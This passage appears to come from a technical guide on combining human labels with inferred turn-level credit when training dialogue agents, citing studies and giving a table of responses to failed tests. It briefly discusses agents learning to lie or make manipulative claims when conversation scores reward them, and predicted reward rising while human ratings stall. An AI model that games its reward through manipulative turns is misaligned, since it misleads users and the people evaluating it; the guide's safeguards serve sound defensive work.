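When credit is right about most turns but wrong about some, developers can keep it and add human labels. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025), which covers rewards for individual reasoning steps, reports that researchers often start automatic labeling from a small human-labeled collection. Most of the evidence on combining human and automatic labels comes from mathematics, and none of the studies below combines a few human turn labels with credit inferred from conversation scores.

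The closest study in dialogue is *Joint Turn and Dialogue level User Satisfaction Estimation on Multi-Domain Conversations*. Experts rated all 20,167 turns in 3,129 Alexa dialogues, and users rated the dialogues. One network learned to predict both kinds of rating by minimising

L_t/(2σ_t²) + L_d/(2σ_d²) + log σ_t + log σ_d

L_t and L_d are the mean squared errors for turns and dialogues, and training adjusts σ_t and σ_d along with the network. For a given error L, the best σ² equals L, so the error is weighted by 1/(2L) and labels that are harder to predict have less influence. The network's predictions correlated with users' dialogue ratings at up to 0.70, compared with 0.43 for a simpler neural network and 0.63 for a model with hand-designed features. The gain may not come from the turn labels alone, because the models differed in other ways. The study also can't show that labeling only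 a few turns is enough, since every turn had a label.

Weighting each source by how predictable it is would be risky for inferred credit. Credit that rises with the turn number is easy to predict, so it would get a large weight, while careful but noisy human marks would get a small one. Setting the weights by how well each source agrees with a separate set of human labels is safer.

In mathematics, a few correct answers can keep training on inferred rewards from going wrong. *TraPO* (2025) uses correct answers for some problems and rewards agreement among the model's own answers for the rest. With correct answers for 10% of the data, it performed nearly as well as training with correct answers for all of it. In *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), models trained only on inferred rewards could peak and then collapse, with accuracy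 plummeting despite high rewards. Adding correct answers kept training stable. These labels apply to final answers, so they are more like trustworthy scores for whole conversations than judgments of individual turns.

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) found that step labels inferred from continuations correlated poorly with human labels, no matter how many continuations were sampled. This suggests a systematic difference that more sampling won't remove. Using the reward model's confidence to help correct the labels raised the model's F1 score for recognising correct steps by up to 27 percentage points. Best-of-N selection with the resulting model improved final answers by 3.2–5.6%.

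Another remedy listed in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) is to keep only the labels on which different sources agree, as the Qwen team did. In dialogue, this filter would discard the labels for both the dull question and the manipulative claim, so it would keep the agent from learning the lie but also from learning to ask the question.

Human labels don't always improve a reward model. In *Instructions are all you need* (2025), a reward model for following instructions was not significantly more accurate when trained on manual labels than on inferred ones. Explicit instructions give an automatic method something definite to check, which open conversation often doesn't. Developers should therefore focus human labeling on the kinds of turn where testing has shown the inferred credit to be wrong.

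### From failed tests to a decision

Developers can control how much they rely on turn credit by giving it its own weight. *TRACE* (2026), a method for agents that use tools, trains on a sum of this form:

training signal = α_out × outcome signal + α_turn × turn credit

Setting α_turn to zero falls back to the conversation score, which doesn't help if that score rewards lies, so any decision has to start with the conversation score. The table lists the response to each failed test, in the order developers should consider them.

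| Failed test | Response |
|---|---|
| Later ratings or fact checks show that the conversation score rewards harmful turns | Stop training on both the credit and the score until the score is corrected |
| Planted harmful turns get as much credit as their neutral versions | Stop training on the credit and fall back to the score |
| With enough labels, within-dialogue agreement is no better than the position baseline, and score-faithfulness tests fail too | Fall back to the score |
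| Late turns get more credit than people's scores justify | Reweight by removing the excess at each position, then test again |
| Credit ranks turns well within dialogues but isn't comparable between them | Reweight by subtracting each dialogue's average, and keep the score as a separate signal |
| Credit is wrong about one kind of turn, such as clarifying questions | Mix in human labels for that kind |
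| Offline credit passes but the turn reward model fails | Retrain the reward model with human labels mixed in, and use the score until it passes |

If false scores don't change the order of the credits, developers should treat the credits as ratings of quality. They can still train on the credits if those credits agree with human judges.

If the within-dialogue correlation is 0.15 with an interval from −0.05 to 0.35, the test is inconclusive rather than failed. Developers can collect more labels, or train once with a small α_turn and once with zero and compare the agents. That comparison should not use the turn rewards. *EIBench*, for example, uses its turn rewards only in training and evaluates agents by the final outcome, so errors in the turn rewards can't directly inflate the reported result.

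The agent's replies change during training, so passing the tests beforehand isn't enough. SOTOPIA-RL's utterances, for example, doubled in length. Developers should repeat the tests at planned checkpoints, and immediately if the predicted reward keeps rising while human ratings stall, or if replies become longer than those in the labeled set or different in kind. They should also repeat the tests when there is a new group of users or a new source of conversation scores.

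Each repeat needs new conversations from the current agent and new held-out labels. With three labeled turns in each of 50 conversations, a correlation of 0.3 would have a 95% interval of about 0.12 to 0.46, under the same assumptions as the earlier sampling table. That is enough to detect a large drop in agreement, but not a small one.
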